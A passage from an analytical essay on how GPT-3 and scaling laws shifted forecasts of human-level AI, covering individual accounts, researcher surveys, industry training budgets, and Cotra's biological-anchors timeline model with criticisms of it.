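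GPT-3 later surprised him by writing simple Python programs. He estimated that Python made up between 0.1 and 1 percent of the training data, and his team had done nothing to select it. He argued from this that more compute and more code would improve the programs enormously. He had viewed the French in much the same way, as an early result that he expected to improve.

All three accounts are retrospective, and their author runs a company whose value depends on scaling having been the right bet. The most credible part is an unflattering admission. He told Patel that when he first looked at GPT-3, he thought the models had already grasped the essence of language, and he wondered whether adding reinforcement learning would be more efficient than adding more scale. He now counts this as a failure of foresight. So for a time, the most impressive demonstration of scaling made one of its leading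 believers somewhat less interested in scaling further. This fits the doubts about pure text prediction in the GPT-3 paper, which he co-wrote.

### Readers of GPT-3's fiction

In the summer of 2020, some people changed their forecasts much more than Irpan did after reading stories and parodies that GPT-3 had written. In one online discussion of this fiction, a reader reported going from a 50 percent chance of human-level AI within 40 years to a 50 percent chance within 10. Others in the discussion said they now expected it sooner but gave no figures.

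That reader had moved from a 50 percent chance of human-level AI within 40 years to a 50 percent chance within ten. If the yearly chance is constant, the earlier estimate implies about a 16 percent chance over the first ten years. Going from 16 percent to 50 percent multiplies the odds by about five. To justify that change, the evidence would have to be about five times as likely if human-level AI is less than a decade away as if it isn't. A few stories are probably not evidence that strong, particularly when a person chose them. Another reader in the same discussion asked to see unfiltered output, to find out how many stories had been generated for each good one. The person who generated the stories replied that the interface failed too often to make a hundred attempts per prompt.

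One reader changed his mind when GPT-3 inferred from its prompt that it should write Harry Potter parodies in a series of different styles. Until then GPT had seemed to him like a very advanced version of a program that picks each word from the few words before it. He wasn't sure that the parodies required reasoning, but he thought he had learned something either way, because if they didn't, imitation could achieve more without reasoning than he had assumed.

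Another reader reached the opposite conclusion from the same material. This person already put the chance of AGI within 20 years at around 20 percent and was alarmed by GPT-3, but then decided that the alarm was mostly unwarranted. GPT-3 was roughly what someone who understood GPT-2 should have expected. If it now seemed to call for a shorter timeline, the reader had misjudged GPT-2 a year earlier. This is the correct way to treat a demonstration that one had predicted, though people rarely write this reasoning down.

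### Scott Aaronson

Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who works on quantum computing, started further from the scaling hypothesis than anyone above. In a 2022 comment on his blog post *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, he recalled the thesis, which he associated with the futurist Ray Kurzweil, that machines would become intelligent more or less by themselves once they matched the brain's computing power. He had considered it "one of the stupidest theses I'd ever heard!" because he thought somebody would still have to work out what to do with the computing power, which might take centuries. By 2022 he thought the thesis had contained more truth than almost anyone imagined in 2000, though he added that new ideas such as the Transformer had mattered too, and that nobody knew whether it held all the way to AGI.

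He had thought that people in general need not worry about AI, and he came to think that they should. He also decided to spend a year at OpenAI working on the theory of AI safety, which is better evidence that he changed his mind than any comment he could have written. He reported that Yudkowsky told him over dinner that he hadn't foreseen the success of pure scaling either, and that it had made his timelines even shorter.

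Aaronson's account doesn't make clear whether the trend in compute or GPT-3's demonstrated abilities changed his mind. His concession to Kurzweil is about compute, which suggests the trend did. But in the same debate he said he was impressed by GPT-3's abilities, while his opponents were more impressed by its blunders. He compared the change of view to the weeks before the pandemic lockdowns of 2020, when one argument or example could be enough to make a person see all the same facts differently.

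Aaronson gave a little more detail in a later post, *On being wrong about AI* (2023). In a 2009 podcast with Yudkowsky, he had said that human-level AI might plausibly be thousands of years away. He "updated, hard" at some point during the pandemic, after seeing the empirical case. Looking back, he thought his mistake was demanding proof only from people who predicted dramatic change, while treating "nothing much will happen" as the safe default. He still knew of no principle that should have led him to the right forecast.

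### Surprise without a shorter timeline

Aaronson's opponent in that debate, the psychologist Steven Pinker, also admitted that GPT-3 and similar models had refuted his intuitions about what a very large network could do. Yet he didn't conclude that AGI was closer, because he thinks the concept is meaningless. He holds that intelligence is always the ability to reach a particular goal in a particular environment, so a better text predictor is just a better gadget. He also noted that GPT-3 had needed about half a trillion words of training text, or some 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children learn to talk well in about three years. That comparison is a good reason to doubt that people learn language the way GPT-3 does, but a weaker reason to doubt that larger models will keep improving, since text was easy to obtain. Pinker himself treats these as separate questions.

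Bill Benzon described a third kind of reaction in *No one had predicted GPT-3. How do you update your priors?* (2022). Aaronson had changed his mind about how near AI was, but Benzon concluded that the space of possible minds was even larger than he had thought. He compared AGI to a string of 10,000 Christmas lights that comes on only when every bulb works. In his example, researchers had replaced 2,037 dead bulbs before GPT-3, and OpenAI then replaced another 100. Nobody knows how many of the others are dead, so replacing those 100 doesn't show how close the string is to lighting up.

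The analogy assumes that researchers have to replace each bulb separately. The case for scaling is that one change, a bigger model, improved performance on dozens of tasks, which is more like replacing many bulbs at once. But Benzon is right that nobody knows how many bulbs are still missing. He attributed his caution to his own experience. Before AI funding collapsed in the 1980s, he had believed that researchers were within 20 years of a program that could read Shakespeare in an interesting way, and he thought that living through a disappointment like that changes a person more than reading about one.

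### Geoffrey Hinton's number

In 2020, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural-network research, remarked that projecting GPT-3's performance forward suggested that the answer to life, the universe and everything was "just 4.398 trillion parameters". *The Scaling Hypothesis* uses the remark as an epigraph.

Hinton's number is 2^42, or 4,398,046,511,104. The exact figure is a joke about Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, in which a giant computer works for millions of years on the question of life, the universe and everything, and answers 42. The remark is not a forecast or evidence that Hinton had changed his mind, because it doesn't state what he believed before or after. But it shows that by then a leading researcher could expect his audience to recognise the idea of extrapolating GPT-3. The joke also depends on the number sounding almost reachable, which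 it did because it was only about 25 times GPT-3's size.

### What these cases can show

| Person | Date of account | Belief before | What moved them | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branwen | 2020 and 2024 | Curves starting to bend | Mainly the trend, then test scores and samples | No figures |
| Irpan | 2020 | AGI median of 2050, half of progress from compute | Trends in methods, tools and scale | Median of 2045, 65% from compute |
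| Amodei | 2023 and 2025 | Scale had worked for speech and games | Mainly the trend, with GPT-2 and GPT-3 outputs | No figures |
| First forum reader | 2020 | 50% within 40 years | Demonstrations | 50% within 10 years |
| Second forum reader | 2020 | About 20% within 20 years | Neither, on reflection | Little or none |
| Aaronson | 2022 and 2023 | Possibly thousands of years | Both, in unknown proportions | From unworried to a year at OpenAI |
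| Benzon | 2022 | The space of possible minds is huge | Surprise at GPT-3 | No shorter timeline |
| Pinker | 2022 | Large networks could do much less | Demonstrations | Changed his view of networks only |

These cases can't be used to estimate how many people changed their minds, because people whose views GPT-3 didn't change had little reason to write about it. Most of them appear in the record only when somebody asked. When Aaronson asked his readers in 2023 whether they had foreseen the boom in generative AI, Ernest Davis, who had tested GPT-3 with Marcus, replied that he hadn't seen it coming in 2010, 2016 or 2019. Another commenter, Mark Srednicki, said he had still seen nothing to make him think that even human-level AI was close.

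The accounts aren't independent either. Irpan thanked Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who later shortened her own timeline, for comments on his draft, and the forum readers were reacting to stories that one enthusiast had collected. When a dozen people read the same blogs and each other's drafts, their accounts may all rest on the same piece of evidence.

Hindsight is a worse problem for the later accounts. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Branwen recalled in May 2022 that most researchers were at first disappointed by the GPT-3 paper. Half a year later, after months of impressive samples, researchers were saying they had predicted it all along. Branwen was not neutral, since those researchers had annoyed him at the time. But the pattern he described is familiar, and it is a reason to trust dated documents over recollections. Irpan gave figures for two dates, and Amodei's recollections are backed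 by papers. Aaronson's earlier position is preserved in a recorded podcast, which makes him uncomfortable.

The timing of the accounts helps a little in separating the effect of the trend from that of the demonstrations. Irpan had changed his estimates before outsiders began experimenting with GPT-3, and Branwen had the loss curve and the paper's test scores from the end of May. Both put a lot of weight on trends. The reader whose timeline moved by 30 years changed it after the fiction appeared, and credited the fiction. This fits with the curve persuading some people and the samples persuading others. But the people who moved early already read scaling papers, so their backgrounds may explain the difference as much as what they saw. Separating the effect of background from the effect of evidence would have required showing the loss curve to one group and the samples to another, and asking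 both for their timelines before and after.

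## How far belief in scaling had spread by 2022: surveys and spending

In surveys from mid-2022, most language researchers still rejected the strongest claim for scaling, and machine-learning researchers more broadly expected human-level AI at about the same date as they had in 2016. But in the two years after GPT-3, companies in at least five countries spent heavily on models of its size or larger.

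### Language researchers in mid-2022

For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. They collected answers in May and June 2022, shortly after Google announced PaLM. Of the 480 people who finished the survey, 327 had co-written at least two papers at the field's main conferences in the previous three years, and the results cover only this group. It made up roughly 5 percent of the approximately 6,300 researchers who met that condition.

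For each statement, respondents chose whether to agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree. There was no neutral option, but they could decline to judge, and the percentages exclude those who did. They then guessed what share of their colleagues would agree.

The survey asked whether respondents agreed with a very strong statement about scaling, that existing techniques, scaled up with the compute and data that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP. Only 17 percent agreed, while respondents guessed on average that 47 percent would, the largest gap between actual and predicted agreement in the survey.

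| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will solve practically any important problem | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 88% | 65% |
| The field should draw more on neighbouring sciences | 82% | 53% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some sense | 51% | 49% |

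Anyone who thought scaling would solve all but one important problem should have disagreed with the first statement. Some of GPT-3's own developers, who had doubts about pure text prediction, might have disagreed too. In the same survey, 57 percent agreed that recent large models were significant steps towards artificial general intelligence. Even if everyone in the 17 percent was also in the 57 percent, about 40 percent of respondents held a view close to the weak scaling hypothesis, that large models were real progress but scale alone would not be enough.

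Some of the 72 percent who saw too much focus on scale may have expected larger models to keep improving but wanted more people working on something else. Those who objected to the focus on scale also tended to think that private firms had too much influence on the field (rank correlation 0.43) and that the carbon footprint of large models was a major concern (0.38). Some of them may have been objecting to the cost of this research and to who could afford it.

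The sample's biases probably work in different directions. About 73 percent of respondents were academics, who could rarely afford to train such models and may have been less keen on them. But 58 percent were in the United States, which has only 35 percent of the members of the field's main association. Americans were about twice as likely as Europeans to think that a text-only model could understand language, and people who thought so were more likely to believe in scaling. The random error on the 17 percent is only about four points either way. The true share could be one half only if the researchers who didn't answer were about three times as likely to believe in scaling as those who did.

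### Why researchers overestimated support for scaling

The gap between 17 and 47 percent partly reflects how respondents made their guesses. They chose one of five bands, such as 40 to 60 percent, and Michael and colleagues averaged the midpoints. A respondent with no idea would probably pick the middle band, which pulls every average towards 50. The average guesses in the table all lie between 47 and 65 percent, although the true figures run from 17 to 88.

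This can't explain why respondents also got the order wrong. They expected scaling to be more popular than the view that explicit linguistic structure will be necessary for some important problems, but the second view was more popular, with 50 percent agreeing. They also expected "hardware and data scaling" to be the most popular answer to a question about where the most influential advances of the next ten years would come from. The most popular answer, with 33 percent, was better formulation of problems and design of tasks.

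Michael and colleagues suggest that public discussion of models such as PaLM did not reflect what researchers thought. That seems right, and it matters for any claim that GPT-3 convinced the field that scale was enough. Someone judging opinion in 2022 from talks and social media could easily have concluded that half of all language researchers believed this. No earlier survey had asked the same question, so the 17 percent figure can't show whether belief in scaling had risen since 2020, though support may well have been lower before GPT-3.

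### Forecasts before and after GPT-3

There is a longer series of surveys on when human-level AI will arrive. The first, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), surveyed researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. It asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated almost all the questions, and a still larger survey followed in 2023.

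Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) collected most of the survey answers for *Forecasting AI Progress* in September and October 2019. In March 2020 they sent a corrected version to people who had missed some questions because of a technical error. All of this happened before GPT-3, and nearly all of it before the scaling-law paper. They also changed the definition, requiring only that machines perform more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them.

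| When people answered | Respondents | What machines must be able to do | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | 352 | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2061 |
| September 2019–March 2020 | 289 | More than 90% of economically relevant tasks | 2060 |
| 2019, same people as in 2016 | 49 | Every task, as in 2016 | 2076 |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | Every task, as in 2016 | 2060 |
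| Autumn 2023 | 2,778 | Every task, as in 2016 | 2047 |

To get each date, the researchers fitted a probability curve to every person's answers, combined the curves and found the year when the combined curve reached 50 percent. Small choices in this procedure shift the date. When Zhang and colleagues applied their method to the 2016 answers, they got 2058 instead of 2061. AI Impacts first reported 2059 for the 2022 survey, and later changes to the code and data cleaning moved it to 2060. A one-year difference between 2016 and 2022 is therefore not evidence of a change.

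AI Impacts described the same result as a timeline about eight years shorter, because human-level AI was forecast to be 45 years away in 2016 and 37 years away in 2022. But six years of that difference are just the time between the two forecasts.

The average forecast therefore shows no visible effect from GPT-3, though the changes in wording could hide one. The 2019 definition was easier to meet, so it should have produced an earlier date than the 2016 definition. When 49 people from the 2016 survey answered the original question again in 2019, their combined forecast had moved from 2062 to 2076. If machine-learning researchers in general had become that much more pessimistic, the 2022 forecast would be about 16 years earlier than their 2019 forecast on the original question, and GPT-3 might explain some of that change. But 49 people is a small sample, and Zhang and colleagues found that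 the change from 2062 was not statistically significant.

One forecast about text did change substantially before GPT-3. In 2016, survey respondents gave a 50 percent chance that an AI would write a *New York Times* bestselling novel by 2059. In the 2019 survey, the date was 2034. Zhang and colleagues thought the change might reflect progress with Transformers. Researchers apparently moved this forecast 25 years earlier without expecting human-level AI any sooner.

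*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reported that the main forecast moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that this had no notable effect on opinion. The surveys could therefore detect a large shift in views, and they showed one after ChatGPT but not after GPT-3. They can't separate ChatGPT's effect from that of GPT-4 or the public warnings about AI in 2023. No survey in the series ran between March 2020 and June 2022, so the series would have missed a burst of excitement in the summer of 2020 that faded within two years.

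The dates in these forecasts are much less trustworthy than the changes between surveys, because the dates depend heavily on how the question was asked. In 2023, half the respondents gave probabilities for fixed numbers of years, and the other half gave the number of years until fixed probabilities. The first group expected a 50 percent chance in 34 years, and the second in 17. The surveys also asked when machines could do every occupation, which should be nearly the same as asking when they could do every task. In 2022 the answer was 2164 for occupations and 2060 for tasks. The drop in 2023 is believable partly because even the first group's 34 years was shorter than the combined figure of 37 from the year before.

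Many researchers evidently thought cheaper compute had driven past AI progress but still expected human-level AI to take decades. The 2022 survey asked how much less progress AI would have made over a past period if hardware had become only 5 times cheaper instead of 20 times. The median answer was 60 percent less, compared with 50 percent less for half as much progress in algorithms and 25 percent less for half as much research effort. The comparison is rough, and Grace and colleagues suspected from the number of extreme answers in 2023 that some people had misunderstood these questions.

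### What OpenAI and its former employees paid for

Training a large model costs millions of dollars, while answering a survey takes a few minutes, so a decision to train a model is better evidence than a survey answer that somebody expected the model to be worth the money.

OpenAI had money for large models before it published its scaling laws. Microsoft announced a $1 billion investment in July 2019 and provided the cluster used to train GPT-3. An outside estimate from 2020 put the model's cost at perhaps $5 million in compute and $10 million in labour. That is about 1.5 percent of Microsoft's investment, so a failure would not have ruined OpenAI. OpenAI's larger commitment was its staff and direction. In a 2020 comment, Branwen compared it to a startup betting on a truth that its rivals had missed, since it could never match DeepMind's funding or staff by following DeepMind's approach.

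Amodei, who had come to believe in scaling through years of experiments, told CFR in 2025 that OpenAI's leadership was generally "on board" with the scaling hypothesis, but that many people inside and outside the company were not. The leadership's support was enough for OpenAI to build GPT-3.

Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic. By his account, which reflects well on his own company, they left because they thought the leadership wasn't taking the safety of such powerful technology seriously enough, not because they disagreed about scaling. Their departure is still indirect evidence that they believed in scaling, because safety is a much more pressing reason to leave if one expects the models to become far more capable. Anthropic raised $124 million in 2021 and $580 million in April 2022.

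### Who trained models as large as GPT-3

The table lists some of the main models at least as large as GPT-3 that companies had announced by April 2022. The last column assumes six operations per parameter per token and uses the developers' published token counts.

| Model | Developer | Announced | Parameters | Training compute (GPT-3 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion | 1 |
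| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs, Israel | August 2021 | 178 billion | 1.0 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | October 2021 | 530 billion | 2.7 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 280 billion | 1.6 |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 540 billion | 8 |

Google had also published a translation model with 600 billion parameters in June 2020 and a language model with 1.6 trillion in January 2021. Both were "mixture of experts" models, which use only a small part of the network for each token, so training them took far less compute than training ordinary models with as many parameters.

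Announcement dates can make companies look slower than they were. DeepMind trained Gopher in November and December 2020, about six months after the GPT-3 paper, but did not describe it publicly until a year later. An outsider in mid-2021 would have thought DeepMind had not responded to GPT-3.

In 2020 Branwen listed the organisations he already expected to train large models, among them Microsoft, Nvidia, Google and Facebook, and said he would watch for newcomers as a sign that belief in scaling was spreading. The newcomers that appeared within about a year included AI21 Labs, as well as Huawei in China and Naver in South Korea, which both announced models of about 200 billion parameters in the first half of 2021. By 2022 he thought both DeepMind and Google's main research group had "moved enormously towards scaling", though he was judging from outside.

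### Jones's forecast of projects 100 times larger

In *Are We in an AI Overhang?* (July 2020), Andy Jones, a machine-learning researcher in London, predicted a much faster reaction. He defined an overhang as a period when people could already build transformative AI but hadn't realized it. He thought GPT-3 would trigger projects 100 times larger at Google, Facebook and similar companies, "with timelines measured in months".

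Jones based his argument on company budgets. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent around $20 billion a year on research and development and a similar amount on capital investment. GPT-3's compute had cost about $5 million, so 100 times as much would cost $500 million at the same prices. Jones thought it entirely plausible that such companies would spend $1 billion or more, and noted that the self-driving car company Waymo was raising $2 billion at a time for a technology much further from market. Compute could also become much cheaper. He estimated that GPT-3's compute had cost about $1,000 per petaflop-day, and that the lowest conceivable price was $25 per petaflop-day, using cheap graphics cards.

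Jones did not think money was the main obstacle. The scaling laws were expected to break down at only about three times GPT-3's compute, but he thought longer passages of text might raise that limit. He estimated that a model using 1,000 times the compute would need about 10 trillion tokens. The world's books alone contain more words than that, so data looked sufficient. He was unsure whether anyone could connect 500,000 chips efficiently.

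Of the obstacles, chip supply was the hardest to reconcile with Jones's schedule. He estimated that GPT-3 had used about 1 percent of the chips Nvidia sold to data centres in a quarter. A project 100 times larger would need a whole quarter's sales, and he expected several companies to start one. He conceded that production would be hard to increase within months.

No such project appeared. When a reader asked about this nine months later, Jones called his post "shrill" and said he regretted not making more concrete predictions. He still saw a substantial chance that someone would reveal a model 10 times larger within 18 months, which he took as the upper limit of "measured in months", but thought 100 times was very unlikely. Counting from the original post, even the forecast of 10 times narrowly failed, as PaLM came after 21 months and used about 8 times GPT-3's compute. The first model to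 come near 100 times was probably GPT-4, which finished training in August 2022 and was built by OpenAI rather than one of the rivals Jones had in mind.

Jones still believed that companies could afford much larger projects. He thought his mistake was assuming that his own reaction to GPT-3 was typical, when he knew of nobody else who had dropped everything to work on AI safety because of it. Persuading the people who controlled the budgets was, in his words, "apparently much harder than I thought".

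He was probably right. The budgets existed, and a company that fully trusted the loss curve had a strong reason to spend more than $15 million. The chip shortage and the engineering that such large systems needed may also have caused some of the delay.

### Other reasons to build a large model

Companies may also train a large model for reasons that have little to do with general intelligence. In the comments on *Are we in an AI overhang?*, Branwen guessed that Google had built its 600-billion-parameter system mainly for use in Google Translate. He also thought better representations of text could be worth billions to Google's search and advertising businesses. Google was already using BERT in search.

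Companies that sell computing have a further motive to build large models. Nvidia makes the chips and Microsoft rents them out, so their joint model advertised both businesses. Microsoft also took an exclusive licence to GPT-3 in September 2020, which gave its rivals a reason to have a large model of their own. Huawei and Naver could offer Chinese and Korean users a model trained mainly on their languages, which would be worth doing even if models larger than GPT-3 were no more useful.

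A lab could match GPT-3 believing only that OpenAI's result was real and useful, but going far beyond it required some confidence that the scaling curve would continue. Most of the models in the table used between one and three times GPT-3's compute, and competition and product plans could account for nearly all of them. PaLM is stronger evidence of belief in scaling, because Google could have built a product like GPT-3 for much less.

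Competition could also discourage spending. Jones worried that if several companies built equally good models, they would compete away the profits, because no patent protects a trained model the way one protects a drug. He expected this to matter only later, since there were still so many human-run systems to replace.

### Why surveys and budgets gave different answers

A survey counts all researchers equally, but a few people with a budget can decide to start a training run. One commenter on Jones's post observed that Google would need just one person who could sign a $15 million cheque and believed the market was large enough. The GPT-3 paper had 31 authors, while about 6,300 people qualified for the NLP survey, most of whom had no say in what any company trained. Respondents recognised how much influence industry had, as 82 percent expected it to produce the most-cited research of the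 next decade and 74 percent thought private firms had too much influence.

The two groups were also answering different questions. Survey respondents were asked whether scale would solve practically any important problem, while executives had to decide whether the next model was worth its price. Even a small chance of a large return can justify that price. If a $15 million model has a 10 percent chance of opening up a business worth $1 billion, its expected value is $100 million. An executive could fund it while thinking it would probably fail, and while disagreeing with the survey's statement, as 83 percent of respondents did.

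Yann LeCun, chief AI scientist at Facebook's parent company, Meta, was a prominent critic of the idea that scale would lead to general intelligence. Writing in 2022, Branwen found it puzzling that the company still kept buying large amounts of hardware and that its most interesting research relied on scale. In May 2022, as Michael and colleagues were collecting their survey answers, Meta released a language model with 175 billion parameters, the same size as GPT-3.

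## Forecasts of advanced AI built on scaling trends

To get a date from a scaling law, a forecaster has to decide how much compute an AI of a given ability would need, then estimate when somebody could pay for it. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, did both in a 2020 report usually called "biological anchors". In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), a podcast interview, she defined the "transformative AI" she was forecasting as software that makes the economy grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25.

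Cotra knew about the scaling laws before OpenAI published them. Kaplan and colleagues thank her and Paul Christiano, who also helped with her report, for discussions and comments on drafts. She worked on the report from May 2019, three months after GPT-2, until about July 2020, when GPT-3's users began posting their samples. She could therefore use the trend when designing her method, but most demonstrations of GPT-3 came too late to affect it.

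### How much compute a brain implies

Cotra started from the human brain, the one known example of general intelligence. Her colleague Joe Carlsmith had estimated that it performs between 10^13 and 10^17 operations a second. The middle of that range, 10^15, is based on about 10^15 synapses, each passing on roughly one signal a second, with about one operation per signal. Cotra assumed that an artificial network would be ten times less efficient, so it would need about 10^16 operations a second.

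The next steps turn running compute into training compute. Scott Alexander's 2022 Astral Codex Ten guide, *Biological Anchors*, explains that a network running at 10^16 operations a second would have about 10^15 parameters, several thousand times as many as GPT-3. To estimate how much data such a network would need for training, Cotra relied largely on the OpenAI results and assumed that data grows with the 0.8 power of model size. Her median was about 22 trillion data points. If each data point takes one second of processing, and training takes three times as many operations as running the network, the total is about 7 × 10^29 operations, or roughly 10^30.

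The total training compute depends on how long each data point lasts. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback immediately, while a model learning to run a company might get it only after years. Cotra called this duration the effective horizon length and measured it in "subjective seconds", where one subjective second is the time a model needs to process what a person takes in during a second. A horizon a thousand times longer requires a thousand times the compute. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, she considered the horizon length the largest source of uncertainty in the report.

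She used three ranges of horizon and added three estimates that count something else:

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, tasks of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
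| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, tasks of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, tasks of 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10 percent covers the possibility that all six estimates are far too low. These are the weights as Alexander reports them; Epoch AI reverses the weights for the short and long horizons.

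The lifetime and evolution anchors are 13 orders of magnitude apart. Cotra calculated the evolution anchor by multiplying about 10^16 seconds by some 10^20 animals alive at once and 10^5 operations a second for each, treating the average ancestor as a nematode worm. For the lifetime anchor, Alexander's simple multiplication gives only 10^24 operations, about three times GPT-3's compute. Cotra set her figure well above that, partly because human designs tend to be less efficient than biological ones, and partly because a very low figure would have implied that existing systems had a good chance of being transformative.

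### From compute to a date

Cotra assumed that three trends would close the gap between the compute an AI needs and the compute a developer can buy. The first was better algorithms. Hernandez and Brown, at OpenAI, had found that matching AlexNet's accuracy took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, a halving every 16 months. Cotra expected slower progress toward a goal that nobody could measure directly, so she assumed a halving every two to three years and capped the total gain.

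She assumed that a dollar bought 10^17 operations in 2020 and that this number would double every two and a half years. She expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion in 2025. After that, the cost would double every two years until it reached 1 percent of the largest economy's output, a limit she based on efforts such as the Manhattan Project.

The table below applies these assumptions to the medium-horizon anchor. In her report, the anchor's requirement halves every two years and can fall by at most a factor of 1,000. The spending limit assumes an American economy of $21 trillion in 2020, growing by 3 percent a year.

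| Year | Operations needed | Operations per dollar | Cost | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3 × 10^34 | 10^17 | $300 quadrillion | About $5 million |
| 2030 | 9 × 10^32 | 1.6 × 10^18 | $590 trillion | $6 billion |
| 2040 | 3 × 10^31 | 2.6 × 10^19 | $1.2 trillion | $180 billion |
| 2044 | 3 × 10^31 | 7.8 × 10^19 | $390 billion | $430 billion |

In this simplified version, which uses one number for each quantity, the budget overtakes the cost in 2044. Cotra used a probability distribution for each anchor's compute and combined the distributions using weights. Epoch AI reports the result as about an 8 percent chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47 percent before 2050 and 78 percent before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

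Alexander tried putting more weight on the lifetime anchor, cutting the spending limit to 0.1 percent of output, slowing economic growth and the fall in prices, and speeding up algorithmic progress. Together, these changes moved the median only from 2052 to about 2065. But some of them offset others, so the small shift reveals little about how sensitive the result is to each one.

He also noticed that Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, had the same median of 2052 in February 2022. Its forecasters could have read Cotra's report, so the agreement isn't independent support. A single median from 2022 also can't show whether GPT-3 changed their forecasts in the summer of 2020.

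### Cotra's shorter timeline in 2022

Two years after the report, Cotra published a new personal forecast that gave transformative AI a 15 percent chance by 2030, 35 percent by 2036 and 60 percent by 2050, with a median of about 2040. In 2020 she had given it 15 percent by 2036 and 50 percent by 2050. Her odds for 2036 had roughly tripled, a smaller change than the fivefold one made by the forum reader who was impressed by GPT-3's fiction.

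She listed her reasons roughly in order of importance:

| Reason for a shorter timeline | Kind |
|---|---|
| Automating AI research would be enough to transform the world, even before AI can do all of science | Change to the model |
| Such an AI may not need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, so training on short tasks may be enough | Change to the model |
| A language model scaled up to about the size of a brain deserves its own anchor | Change to the model |
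| Profits and AI assistance could speed up spending and research | Change to the model |
| Deep learning had kept scaling, with no major counterexample | Trend |
| Some benchmark scores had risen faster than forecasters predicted | Closest to demonstration |
| A dollar had bought nearly ten times more compute in 2020 than she assumed | Corrected input |

Most of the change in Cotra's forecast came from rethinking what kind of AI would be transformative and how it would learn, and little came from new observations. She had already put an 80 percent chance on the assumption that scaling up 2020 methods would work with a large but not astronomical amount of compute. Becoming certain of it would have multiplied her probabilities by only 1.25, raising 15 percent to about 19 percent. The price correction was equivalent to two to three years at the report's growth rates. She had not closely followed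 the benchmark scores and was unsure how much they should count.

The third reason is partly an argument from trends, since it gives weight to the idea of simply continuing from GPT-3. But the scaling results also gave Cotra a reason to lengthen her timeline. DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments implied that training data should grow in proportion to model size. She had fixed the model's size by comparison with the brain, so the model would need more data than she had thought.

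One reader objected that finding a better way to train models can't make advanced AI harder to build, because anyone could still use the old method. Another explained that the effect depends on the forecaster's target, since a better method makes a given loss easier to reach but makes a well-trained network with 10^15 parameters more expensive. The objection seems right about cost, and it exposes a weakness in the anchors, because the scaling laws don't require the model to be the size of a brain.

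Cotra suspected that she was changing her mind too slowly, because a big change would make her earlier work look bad. She also acknowledged pressure in the opposite direction. Most of her social circle expected AI soon, and for two years she had constantly heard that her timeline was too long and hardly ever that it was too short.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky rejected the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a December 2021 essay written as imaginary conversations. It opens with Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that strong AI would arrive around 2010. Moravec had estimated the brain's processing power and extrapolated when computers would match it. They did so in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

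A defender of Cotra's report can answer that Moravec counted only the compute needed to run a brain-sized program and left out the far larger amount needed to train one. Yudkowsky thought the error was more fundamental. He pointed out that the brain also uses about 20 watts, and nobody concludes that AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. Brains and AI systems use energy in completely different ways, and he saw no reason to think they use computation in similar ways.

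He also doubted that a steady rate of algorithmic progress could represent the effect of new ideas. He calculated that Cotra's rate implied algorithms had become about 50 times more efficient since 2006. If so, researchers using 2006 methods and 50 times the compute should have been able to match any 2021 system, which he thought absurd. He expected new methods to bring AI sooner than the report suggested, but declined to give his own probability distribution.

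Several replies defended compute as a guide to progress. Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, argued that compute had grown by many orders of magnitude and research labour by only a few. He also argued that many new methods appear because the compute to use them has become available. Mark Xu suggested that each algorithm improves with compute up to some limit, and that a new algorithm mainly raises the limit. He cited the 2020 comparison of Transformers with LSTMs.

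Christiano compared algorithmic and hardware progress in chess. Modern algorithms would have let a program win the 1995 computer championship with about 50 times less compute, while modern hardware would have cut the cost more than a thousandfold. He added that algorithms mattered more than hardware for reaching the 2015 standard of play, because the old algorithms could hardly reach it however much compute they used.

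These replies are good reasons to watch compute, but they don't show that the brain's operation count can be used to infer how much computation an AI needs. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, gave a more modest defence in his Cold Takes blog post *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He argued that if even a wasteful method becomes affordable this century, a more efficient one could arrive sooner. That argument can hold even if the anchors are far off, though it supports a range of dates better than a median of 2052.

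### Scoring the 2020 assumptions

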